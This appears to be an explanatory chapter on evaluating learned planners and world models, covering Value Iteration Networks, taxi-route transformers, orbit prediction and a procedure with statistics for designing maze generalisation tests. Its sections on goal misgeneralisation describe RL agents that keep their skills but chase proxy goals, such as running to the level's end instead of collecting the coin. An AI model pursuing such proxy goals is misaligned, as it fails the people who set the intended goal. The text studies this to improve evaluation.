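The Value Iteration Network did poorly in the tests on larger maps by Nardelli and colleagues, but its original results are a good example of how a score can mislead. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, built it around *value iteration*, a standard planning method. The method gives every place s a value V(s), the total reward that an agent starting there can expect if it always acts as well as possible. It begins with arbitrary values and repeats one update:

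V(s) ← max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ].

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in place s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action leads to place s′. The sum runs over all places s′, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Once the values stop changing, the best action in each place is the one with the largest total in the brackets.

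On a grid, a move leads only to a neighbouring cell, so the sum covers a 3 by 3 patch of cells. A convolutional filter computes this kind of weighted sum, so Tamar and colleagues gave the network one filter for each action, took the largest result in each cell and fed it back through the same filters. Repeating this K times carries out K rounds of value iteration. They chose K in proportion to the size of the map so that information from the goal could reach every cell. The network had to learn the filter weights and how to turn a picture of the map into rewards. After training, its rewards were very high at the goal, very negative at obstacles and slightly negative everywhere else, although it had not been given these values.

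The researchers trained the network on the best moves for random maps and tested it on new maps of the same size. They did the same with two ordinary convolutional networks with no planning part. The table compares the planning network with one of these, a fully convolutional network. A move counts as wrong if it differs from the one an exact planner made.

| Map | Planner, wrong moves | Planner, goal reached | Convolutional, wrong moves | Convolutional, goal reached |
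|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 by 8 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 1% | 97.3% |
| 16 by 16 | 5% | 99.3% | 7% | 88.3% |
| 28 by 28 | 11% | 97% | 9% | 76.6% |

On the largest maps, the convolutional network made fewer wrong moves than the planner but failed on almost a quarter of its trips, so comparing only wrong moves would have led to choosing the worse network.

Most of the wrong moves must have been harmless. If mistakes were random and each one ended the trip, the planner would complete only about 10% of 20-step trips and the convolutional network about 15%. Tamar and colleagues explain that the planner makes its errors on less important parts of the route, while the ordinary networks learn the easily predictable moves but still fail at the whole task. They also tested a planner with separate weights for each repetition. On 16 by 16 maps, 5% of its moves were wrong, the same share as the original, but it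 reached the goal in 95.6% of trips instead of 99.3%.

### Harmless errors and fatal ones

The two measures can differ widely in the toy room. In the empty 10 by 10 room, any cell that touches neither of the two walls meeting at the door has two equally good moves, one along each axis. Suppose the exact solver always records the move along x, and a network always moves along y first. The network walks a shortest route from every cell, but it disagrees with the solver in 81 of the 99 cells outside the door, so its step error is 82%.

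Suppose that in the room with a wall at x = 5 and a single gap at (5,9), a second network makes the best move in every cell except the gap, where it turns back. Its step error is about 1%, because it is wrong in one of 90 cells. However, an agent that starts in the gap or behind the wall ends up walking back and forth at the gap forever, so the network fails from 41 of the 90 starting cells.

Counting every move that shortens the remaining route as correct would fix the first problem but not the second. *Gated Path Planning Networks* (Lee, Parisotto and colleagues, 2018) avoided both problems by following the network's moves from every cell of each test maze. It reported how many of these routes reached the goal and how many were as short as possible. On unseen 15 by 15 mazes, the best Value Iteration Network reached the goal from 94.1% of cells and took a shortest route from 93.9%.

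They also replaced the Value Iteration Network's update with a general-purpose recurrent one that has no built-in maximum over actions. The new network reached the goal from 99.5% of cells and took a shortest route from 99.2%. Its lead over the original was larger when both were trained on fewer mazes, where a built-in planning method should have helped most. The original was hard to train, so the comparison may reflect differences in training more than differences in planning. Still, if a network designed to carry out value iteration succeeds, that is weak evidence that value iteration was the reason.

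### The coin and the cheese

A better measure cannot distinguish two rules that give the same answers throughout the test. CoinRun agents had almost no generalisation gap after training on enough levels, but the coin was always at the far right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

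*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. An agent that dies or gets stuck has a different problem, because its skills have not carried over. Langosco and colleagues produced goal misgeneralisation in several games.

| Game | Always true in training | Change in the test | What the agent did |
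|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is at the right-hand end | The coin can be anywhere | Ran to the end, usually without the coin |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is in the upper right corner | The cheese can be anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | The target is a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

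The maze with a line has no correct answer, because nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered. In the last game, only opening chests earned a reward, but collecting every key had been a good strategy while keys were scarce.

Even when a network clearly hasn't learned the intended rule, several other rules may still explain its behaviour. The CoinRun agent could have learned to run right or to run to the end wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable, and the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimate just before the wall, and the estimate hardly changed when the coin was visible. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had therefore learned different substitutes for the goal.

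The raw success rate would have obscured all this, because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent collected the coin 55.50% of the time. The standard agent's rate was only 3.63 percentage points higher, plausibly because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. A reader could easily mistake a score of 59% for evidence of a half-learned goal. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than one for which the coin was invisible, so the coin may have had some influence.

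In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could handle coins anywhere in the level.

The maze agent needed more varied training than the coin agent. Langosco and colleagues widened the corner region where the cheese could appear in training from 1 to 16 cells across. As the region grew, the agent succeeded more often in fully random mazes, but it kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. This may be because going to the upper right is still a good first guess when the cheese is near there. But going right should also have been a good first guess for coins in the last 20% of a level, so the difference between the two games is still unexplained.

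### What the maze agent responds to

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the agent trained with cheese in the 5 by 5 corner region. It uses about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate at a point called the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so neither "it learned to go to the corner" nor "it learned to find the cheese" is a good description.

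Its choices were partly predictable. Always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, and a simple statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to reach the cheese when

- the cheese was close to the top right corner in a straight line,
- the walk from the decision square to the cheese was short,
- the decision square was close to the cheese in a straight line, even through walls.

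The first distance fits the training mazes, where the cheese was never far from the corner. monte m, a contributor to an online discussion of the agent, plotted its success rate and found that the agent always succeeded when the cheese lay inside the training region, and succeeded less often the farther the cheese was from the corner.

The third result is interesting because straight-line distance would be irrelevant to an agent that plans by counting steps, but it is also the least certain. In a separate analysis, Peli Grietzer found that straight-line distance was closely correlated with walking distance, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out straight-line distance did not reduce the accuracy. The evidence for walking distance is stronger. When the researchers edited the walls to lengthen the walk without changing the straight-line distances,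 the agent became less likely to turn towards the cheese.

Mini and colleagues then looked inside the network, about halfway through, where it represents the maze as 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers. In 11 of these grids, the high values followed the cheese. To test whether the agent used these 11 grids, they replaced them with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Changing one of the 32,768 numbers often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze.

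The network therefore represents the position of the cheese and uses it, even though the agent often goes elsewhere. Similarly, π0.5 could locate a moved object but still reached for its old position. Moving the actual cheese influenced the agent more than editing all 11 grids did, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

### What a passed test rules out

Many rules can pass the same test and still disagree in environments that weren't tested. If 20 environments are untested and each has two possible answers, 2²⁰ rules pass, or just over a million. Testing more environments reduces the number, but if the range of environments is unlimited, no finite set of tests can leave only one rule.

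Most of these rules are absurd, and no training procedure would be likely to produce them. A few are plausible, and a test is worth as much as it does to eliminate those. Bayes' rule makes this precise for the intended rule and one rival:

odds after a pass = odds before · P(pass | intended rule) / P(pass | rival).

If the coin is always at the right-hand end, an agent that collects coins and an agent that runs right both pass. The likelihood ratio is 1, so passing any number of these levels doesn't change the odds that the agent learned to collect coins rather than run right. If the coin can be anywhere, an agent that ignores it might still collect it 55.5% of the time, as the baseline did. Each pass then multiplies the odds by 1/0.555, or about 1.8. If a true coin collector never fails and the levels are independent, ten passes in a row multiply the odds by about 360.

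*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls the two kinds of level "non-distinguishing" and "distinguishing". In one of its mazes, a mouse has to collect cheese that lies on a dish. The shortest path to the cheese is also the shortest path to the dish, so it is impossible to tell from the score which one the mouse is heading for. Moving the dish away from the cheese usually makes the two goals distinguishable, but not if the mouse cannot reach the cheese, because then every policy gets zero reward.

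Ruling out one alternative explanation does little to rule out the others. Bansal and colleagues ruled out many when they tested their solver on much larger mazes, but dead-end filling would have passed the same tests, and the solver's answers turned out to match that method's.

### Taxi routes and street maps

Researchers have the same disagreement about networks that predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next word of a text or the next turn of a taxi. To predict well, a network may have to learn a *world model*, an internal representation of how its environment is laid out and what each action leads to. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined this with taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks received a starting point, a destination and the turns so far, and predicted the next turn. They never received the map, which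 has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

Almost every predicted turn was legal, but legality is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues show why with a version of Connect Four on a board with 7 columns and 1,000 rows, where players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

They proposed two stricter tests. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should accept the same continuations after both (*compression*). If two routes reach different intersections or have different destinations, it should recognise which continuations are legal after one but not the other (*distinction*). The table gives three networks' scores on both tests, where 1 is perfect, and the share of their routes that were valid when random legal turns replaced 10% of their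 choices.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | almost 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest paths with varied street lengths | almost 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

The first network found a true shortest path for 97% of the pairs of places it had not seen together in training, but it could barely handle detours. Even the network trained on random walks failed half of the compression test. When Vafa and colleagues drew a map from its routes, some streets ran in impossible directions and others passed above the rest of the city. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true map.

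Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and reached a different conclusion. For each intersection, they averaged the network's internal state over many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections. This gave them a pattern for each intersection, and with these patterns they could read the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. They also replaced the pattern for the taxi's position with that of another intersection next to the destination. In 93.0% of 200 trials, the network then chose the turn that would have been right from the new position. With the pattern of a random intersection, it did so in 8.0%.

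The network also encoded which streets connect the intersections, though less perfectly. Its routes still produced a strange map because the patterns of thousands of intersections overlap, and when the signal for the current position is weak, the pattern of another intersection can override it. The network then picks a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. The signal was weakest late in long rides that were still far from their destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the rides in the map test.

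Beckmann and colleagues checked this by strengthening the correct position after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. They also inspected 94 pairs of routes that had failed the compression test, and in every pair the network had placed both routes at the correct intersection. The failures therefore reflected unreliable use of a largely correct map.

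This doesn't extend to the other two networks. With the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the position from the network trained on shortest paths at only 12.7% of intersections, although its routes were nearly always the shortest possible. That network did have a poor map, despite its success in ordinary rides.

The training objective can also change what a network learns without changing its score on the easy test. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) compares four training methods on the taxi data. The networks all scored 100% on legal next turns, but the maps drawn from their routes differed, and the most consistent map came from a network that also had to predict its own next internal state. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression when networks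 predict several turns at once.

### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

For planetary orbits, two rules are both correct over the whole training range. Kepler described an orbit as an ellipse, while Newton derived it from the force of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network that accurately predicted orbits, even in solar systems absent from its training data. They then trained it further on a small number of correct force values and had it predict the rest. A network that relied on Newton's mechanics should have done this well, but the predicted forces implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed with the sample of solar systems.

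In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received positions. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks plain coordinates, added some noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network could use. They then tested how well a linear formula could recover the force, or the shape of the ellipse, from the network's internal state, with a score of 1 meaning perfect recovery.

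| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network seems to compute forces when it is given two positions of the planet and to fit an ellipse when it is given 100. The network given 100 positions made smaller prediction errors, so anyone choosing on that basis would choose it. The choice would matter if a second star passed close to the planet, because Newton's law would still hold but the orbit would no longer be an ellipse. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to perform better in such unfamiliar cases, but they describe this as speculation.

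### Whether behaviour is enough

Evidence from inside a network can distinguish between rules that give the same answers in every available test. It can also suggest where the network will fail. After finding the weak position signal, Beckmann and colleagues could identify the long, unfinished rides in which it was weakest.

But to find internal evidence, researchers have to know what to look for, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and a network may use a rule nobody has thought of. Finding a quantity inside a network also doesn't show that the network uses it. Both orbit networks scored about 0.9 for the quantity they apparently did not rely on, probably because force and shape are related in any orbit. Editing the internal state, as in the taxi and cheese experiments, gives much better evidence of use.

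The result can also depend on how researchers read the network. Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained a simple readout on the last layer of their shortest-path network, and it identified the taxi's position in 91% of cases. This is hard to reconcile with the 12.7% of intersections that Beckmann and colleagues found, although the two figures measure slightly different things.

A good internal map does not guarantee good behaviour either. Beckmann and colleagues compared the large random-walk network with a smaller one whose map was about equally good. The smaller network completed 96.7% of the difficult rides without an illegal turn, while the larger one completed 91.5%.

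Most users, like the taxi company, want correct answers over a stated range of environments, and any rule that provides them will do. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, an agent that just runs to the right is good enough. Vafa, Chen and colleagues even define recovery of a world model by behaviour alone. By their definition, a network has recovered the map if it accepts exactly the possible routes.

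As with same-generator tests, though, users have to know in advance what will vary. The shortest-path network produced valid routes 99% of the time in ordinary rides, but only 69% when random legal turns replaced 1% of its choices. A company that had tested only ordinary rides would have measured the network's performance on them correctly, but would have been unprepared for detours around closed roads.

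## How to design a test that settles the question

Researchers can often agree on what a score shows if they settle the question before anyone runs the network. The following procedure has room for the tests that each view asks for, and it commits everyone in advance to what each outcome would mean:

1. State the range of environments that the mapping should cover.
2. List the rival rules and what each one predicts.
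3. Choose environments on which the predictions differ.
4. Fix the measure and the pass mark.
5. Run the network and the controls.
6. Report the result for every combination of settings.

The example is a network trained on 50,000 9-by-9 mazes, like the solvers Knutson and colleagues tested. The training mazes have no loops and always start at a dead end. The network's developers hope it has learned to find shortest paths.

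### The range and the rival rules

Suppose the network is meant to work in square mazes from 9 by 9 to 49 by 49, with or without a loop, from any starting point. Oblong mazes are outside this range, so the developers cannot claim that the network solves them, however well it does on square ones.

At least five rules would give the right answer for every training maze. The table shows the share of new mazes each rule should solve when only one property changes.

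| Rule | 9 by 9, as in training | 49 by 49 | Start at a junction | One loop on the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | as lookup baseline | no answer | as lookup baseline | as lookup baseline |
| A rule that needs a dead-end start | 100% | 100% | below 100% | unclear |
| Dead-end filling | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| First route found | 100% | 100% | 100% | about 50% |
| Shortest-path search | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

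The fourth rule is to follow one passage, turn back when blocked, and stop at the first route that reaches the goal. This always gives the right answer in mazes without loops, but in a maze with a loop the route may take the longer side. Knutson and colleagues show such an answer from IT-Net, a valid route that was longer than necessary.

Only the last column separates the bottom three rules. Writing each rival rule as a program lets researchers compare its wrong answers with the network's, maze by maze. If the results fit none of the rules, the list is incomplete.

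### Mazes on which the rules disagree

Researchers need a generator that can change one property at a time. *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues, 2023) presents maze-dataset, the free software that Knutson and colleagues used. The user chooses the size, seed and generation method, and can filter out near-duplicates or mazes with short routes. The software finds a shortest path for each maze and saves the settings with the mazes, so others can check what changed.

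The maze generator's loop setting opens each wall with a fixed probability, which produces more loops in larger mazes. Opening a single wall in a loop-free maze is better for this test because it always creates exactly one loop. An exact solver then checks that the start and the goal are connected by two routes of different lengths. The new opening should create a shorter route in half the mazes and a longer one in the other half. A network that ignores the opening or picks a route at random then scores 50%, while one that only fills in dead ends scores zero.

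The test mazes also have to be drawn like the training mazes. According to *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (2021), the original 9 by 9 mazes use 2 by 2 pixels for each cell and a black border three pixels wide, so each picture is 24 pixels across. A larger maze should keep the same cell size and border and take up more pixels. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), Rodríguez Salgado built MazeBench, a set of 110 mazes for testing commercial models, and drew every maze at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. A cell is about 205 pixels across in a 5 by 5 maze and 51 in a 20 by 20 maze, so a lower score on larger mazes could come from the smaller cells. *Chain-of-Sketch* (2024) avoided this problem by training on easier mazes of the same size.

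### Matching the difficulty

Larger mazes usually have longer routes, so a network that fails on them may be failing because of route length rather than maze size. Researchers can control for this by choosing starts and goals so that the shortest path is between 16 and 24 moves at every maze size. They should also test a second set with starts and goals anywhere, because that is what users will have. If the network solves the 49 by 49 mazes in the first set but fails on those in the second, long routes are the likely cause. If it fails on both, the cause is probably something about the larger image.

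A maze's difficulty depends on more than path length. *Chain-of-Sketch* notes that methods of generating mazes also differ in how often the paths branch. Using one method throughout and counting the junctions along each route would guard against differences in branching.

New environments can also be easier than the training ones. *BiPreManip* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, divided objects at random into training and unseen sets. In some categories, every method did consistently better on the unseen objects because some of them happened to have simpler shapes. A small generalisation gap there would be weak evidence of what the robots had learned.

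### Varying size and layout together

The mazes in the worked case come in three sizes (9 by 9, 19 by 19 and 49 by 49), with or without a loop, and with the start at a dead end or a junction, which makes twelve combinations. The one that matches the training mazes is a same-generator test. Four others differ from it in only one way (two in size, one in whether the maze has a loop, and one in having a junction start), so they show what each change does on its own.

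The remaining combinations show whether the changes make each other worse, which testing each change alone cannot show. Suppose a network solves 99% of small mazes without loops, 96% of small mazes with a loop and 90% of large mazes without loops. If the two changes acted independently, it should solve about 87% of large mazes with a loop (0.90 × 0.96 / 0.99). A score of 60% would mean loops are a much bigger problem in large mazes, perhaps because the network cannot compare long distances accurately.

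Such effects do occur. Fei and colleagues tested their robot policies with two things changed at once. When they changed object layout along with camera position, starting pose or image noise, the results differed from what independence predicts by more than chance would explain. They found no clear effect when they changed layout along with lighting.

If a test changes a room's position and layout together, a failure could come from either change. The unseen rooms in *Before We Adapt* (2026) differed from the training rooms in both ways, so the researchers ran further tests that changed position alone, layout alone, and then both. Shifting the room without altering its layout caused growing errors in networks that received coordinates, while networks that received distances were much more stable.

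The results apply most directly to new mazes with the tested settings. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (2026) separates *fixed* factors, which the experimenters set, from *random* factors, which they sample. In the maze test, size is fixed and the arrangement of walls is random. Results from a thousand 49 by 49 mazes support a claim about other mazes of that size, but extending the claim to 39 by 39 mazes also requires assuming that nothing unusual happens between the tested sizes.

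### What the controls rule out

The exact solver confirms that every test maze has a solution and that each planned change alters the answers as intended. Someone has to check separately that the network's input contains all the information the solver uses, because no policy could pass without it.

The **lookup baseline** shows whether stored answers could explain the score on new 9 by 9 mazes. It has none for larger mazes.

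An untrained network has the same design as the trained one but random parameters. Its score shows how much of the trained network's score comes from the design and the scoring method alone. This control doesn't show whether the design makes some rules easier to learn than others.

The last control is to **retrain the same architecture on the changed mazes**, with separate mazes for training and testing, to check whether this kind of network can do the task at all. If the retrained network solves mazes with loops and the original does not, the original's failure comes from what it learned in training, though not necessarily from memorisation. If the retrained network also fails, the architecture may be unable to represent the rule, like the 18-parameter model that had nowhere to store distances, or the training may have been inadequate. The original's failure is then weak evidence about what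 it learned.

If a network receives pictures, it is easy to also check whether it can read them. MazeBench includes eight mazes with few or no walls. GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning solved all eight, but only one of the 15 mazes in which a quarter of the cells could be walls, so reading the picture was probably not its main difficulty. It probably was for Claude Opus 4.7, which solved 31% of mazes from pictures and 90% when Rodríguez Salgado gave it the same mazes as text.

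### The measure and the pass mark

The main measure could be the share of mazes for which the network gives a shortest valid path. MazeBench instead compares each answer with a list of up to 50 shortest paths, so it could reject a correct answer if the maze has more than 50. Researchers should also record how often the network's output matches what each rival rule would produce, including when the rule is wrong.

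The test also needs a fixed rule for when to stop repeating, such as when the output has not changed for 50 repetitions or after 3,000 repetitions in total.

The pass mark depends on what the network will be used for. A developer who needs it to solve 90% of mazes could require an observed score of 95% in every combination, which leaves room for sampling error. An average across combinations would be a poor substitute, because a network that fails every maze in one of twelve combinations can still average almost 92% if each combination has the same number of mazes.

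The team should write down what it will conclude from each likely pattern of results. Passing everywhere would support the claim that the network finds shortest paths within the stated range. If the network passes everywhere except in mazes with loops, and its output there matches dead-end filling, the results would instead support the claim that it learned dead-end filling. For readers who treat memorisation as a matter of degree, the team can also score the network on 1,000 training mazes and report the generalisation gap. Those who prefer error curves can plot each group's error against its distance from the training mazes.

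### How many mazes to test

If the test mazes are independent random samples, *Hoeffding's bound* limits how far the observed success rate is likely to be from the true one. With n mazes, the difference is at most

√( ln(2/0.05) / (2n) )

with at least 95% confidence. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) lists this among the standard methods for a limited number of robot trials. The last column below gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, if the network makes no mistakes.

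| Mazes tested | Margin of error by Hoeffding's bound | Failure rate still possible after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43 points | 26% |
| 100 | 14 points | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 4 points | 0.3% |

The last column is calculated exactly as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which Gao and colleagues approximate as 3/n. Hoeffding's bound holds for any success rate but is very loose near 0% and 100%. After 100 successes in 100 mazes, its one-sided version still allows a failure rate of up to 12%. The *Clopper–Pearson interval* gives exact limits for any number of failures and is the better choice for very high or low scores. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses it to certify control policies.

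Many published tests are much too small for such claims. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, reviewed 113 methods for controlling robot hands and found that only 70 of the papers state how many trials they ran. Among papers that give the number of trials for each reported rate, the most common number is ten. The groups in MazeBench are also small. GPT-5.5 solved 13 of 15 mazes in the group that varied size, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 62% to 96%.

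The sample size is the number of environments, not the number of steps or pixels. The pixels of one maze are right or wrong together, so treating the 57,600 pixels in a hundred 9 by 9 mazes as independent would wrongly shrink the margin of error from 14 points to about half a point. Similarly, an attempt of 1,000 steps is one trial, as Gao and colleagues point out, and five attempts in one maze do not count as five mazes.

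Testing both networks on the same mazes reduces the number of mazes needed. McNemar's test uses only the mazes that one network solves and the other doesn't, so mazes that are easy or hard for both add no noise. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 shared environments are usually enough to detect a difference of 20 percentage points, compared with about 100 per network if they are not shared. This assumes that the networks disagree on 30% of environments. Smaller differences take far more environments to detect. Gao and colleagues estimate that distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 per network without sharing.

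Testing twelve combinations makes it more likely that at least one result will be misleading by chance. For all twelve margins of error to hold at once with 95% confidence, the margin for 1,000 mazes must grow from about 4 points to 5.6. If the network has to pass in every combination, this correction is unnecessary, because adding combinations doesn't make the network more likely to pass by luck.

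Generating this many mazes takes little time. According to Ivanitskiy and colleagues' timings, 1,000 loop-free mazes of about 49 by 49 take roughly half a minute on one processor. Running the network can be the slower step, which is why Knutson and colleagues limited their size test to 100 mazes of each size.

### How many training runs

Testing one trained network on a thousand mazes gives a precise score for that network but little evidence about whether the same training would work again. Tran and colleagues, for example, got very uneven results across runs. A claim about the training method therefore needs evidence from several networks, each trained from a different random starting point.

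Three runs can mislead even if they agree. On two tasks in *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe control, three runs happened to give similar results, but the next 17 contradicted them. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) found a similar problem in a game where each run either solves the task or fails completely. The average score was −178.6 over three runs, two of which had failed, and −144.9 over ten.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) recommends at least five runs and reporting the median. Five is a reasonable minimum given the compute required, but the median is a poor summary of all-or-nothing results because it would look excellent even if two of the five runs failed. Reporting every run avoids this problem. The calculation for mazes without failures also applies to training runs. Five successes in five runs are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%, and ten in ten with a rate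 as high as 26%.

More elaborate statistics don't make up for a lack of runs. *Position* (2024) examined *bootstrap* intervals, which estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the existing results. With few runs, these intervals often missed the true value, and reliable ones took at least 20 to 50 times more computing. Someone who will use only one network can avoid most of that computing by testing that network and making no claim about the method.

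### Using the same test more than once

If the network fails, its developers will probably change it and test it again. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the test set is then no longer independent of the network, because earlier scores influenced the network's design. This is called *adaptive overfitting*.

In theory, choosing networks based on earlier test scores can make later scores much less reliable. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) compares two ways of testing k networks on n cases. If the team picks all the networks in advance, the margin of error grows very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of k. If it picks each network after seeing earlier scores, the worst-case margin is exponentially worse, and the guarantee becomes useless once k reaches n.

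In practice, using the same test data to choose and score models often inflates scores only slightly. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes new test sets that researchers built for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 after years of reuse. Scores generally fell on the new sets, but little or none of the drop was due to adaptive overfitting, and newer networks still did better than older ones. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and chose the best training settings using either the test data or separate data. Using the test data raised scores, but often by less than other sources of noise, and it hardly changed the ranking when every model was tuned that way.

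That is reassuring for rankings but less so for a pass mark, where a one-point rise can turn a failure into a pass. The risk is also avoidable with a maze generator, because the team can develop the network on one set of mazes and generate new ones for the final test. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) does this with robots, making its final decision on fresh scenarios.

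Testing on new mazes with the same settings doesn't prevent developers from tuning the network to those settings. After several rounds, they may have a network that handles only the three chosen sizes. Holding back one combination of settings until the end, such as 39 by 39 mazes with a loop, would expose this and also test a size between those already used.

### Reporting checklist

- The range that the claim covers, and the generator's version, settings and seeds.
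- The rival rules, their predictions and the programs that implement them.
- The measure, stopping rule and pass mark, and when the team fixed them.
- The number of mazes tested and solved in every combination, with confidence intervals.
- The range of path lengths in each combination.
- The score of every control.
- The score of every training run, including failures.
- How often the team had already used the test mazes, and what it changed afterwards.
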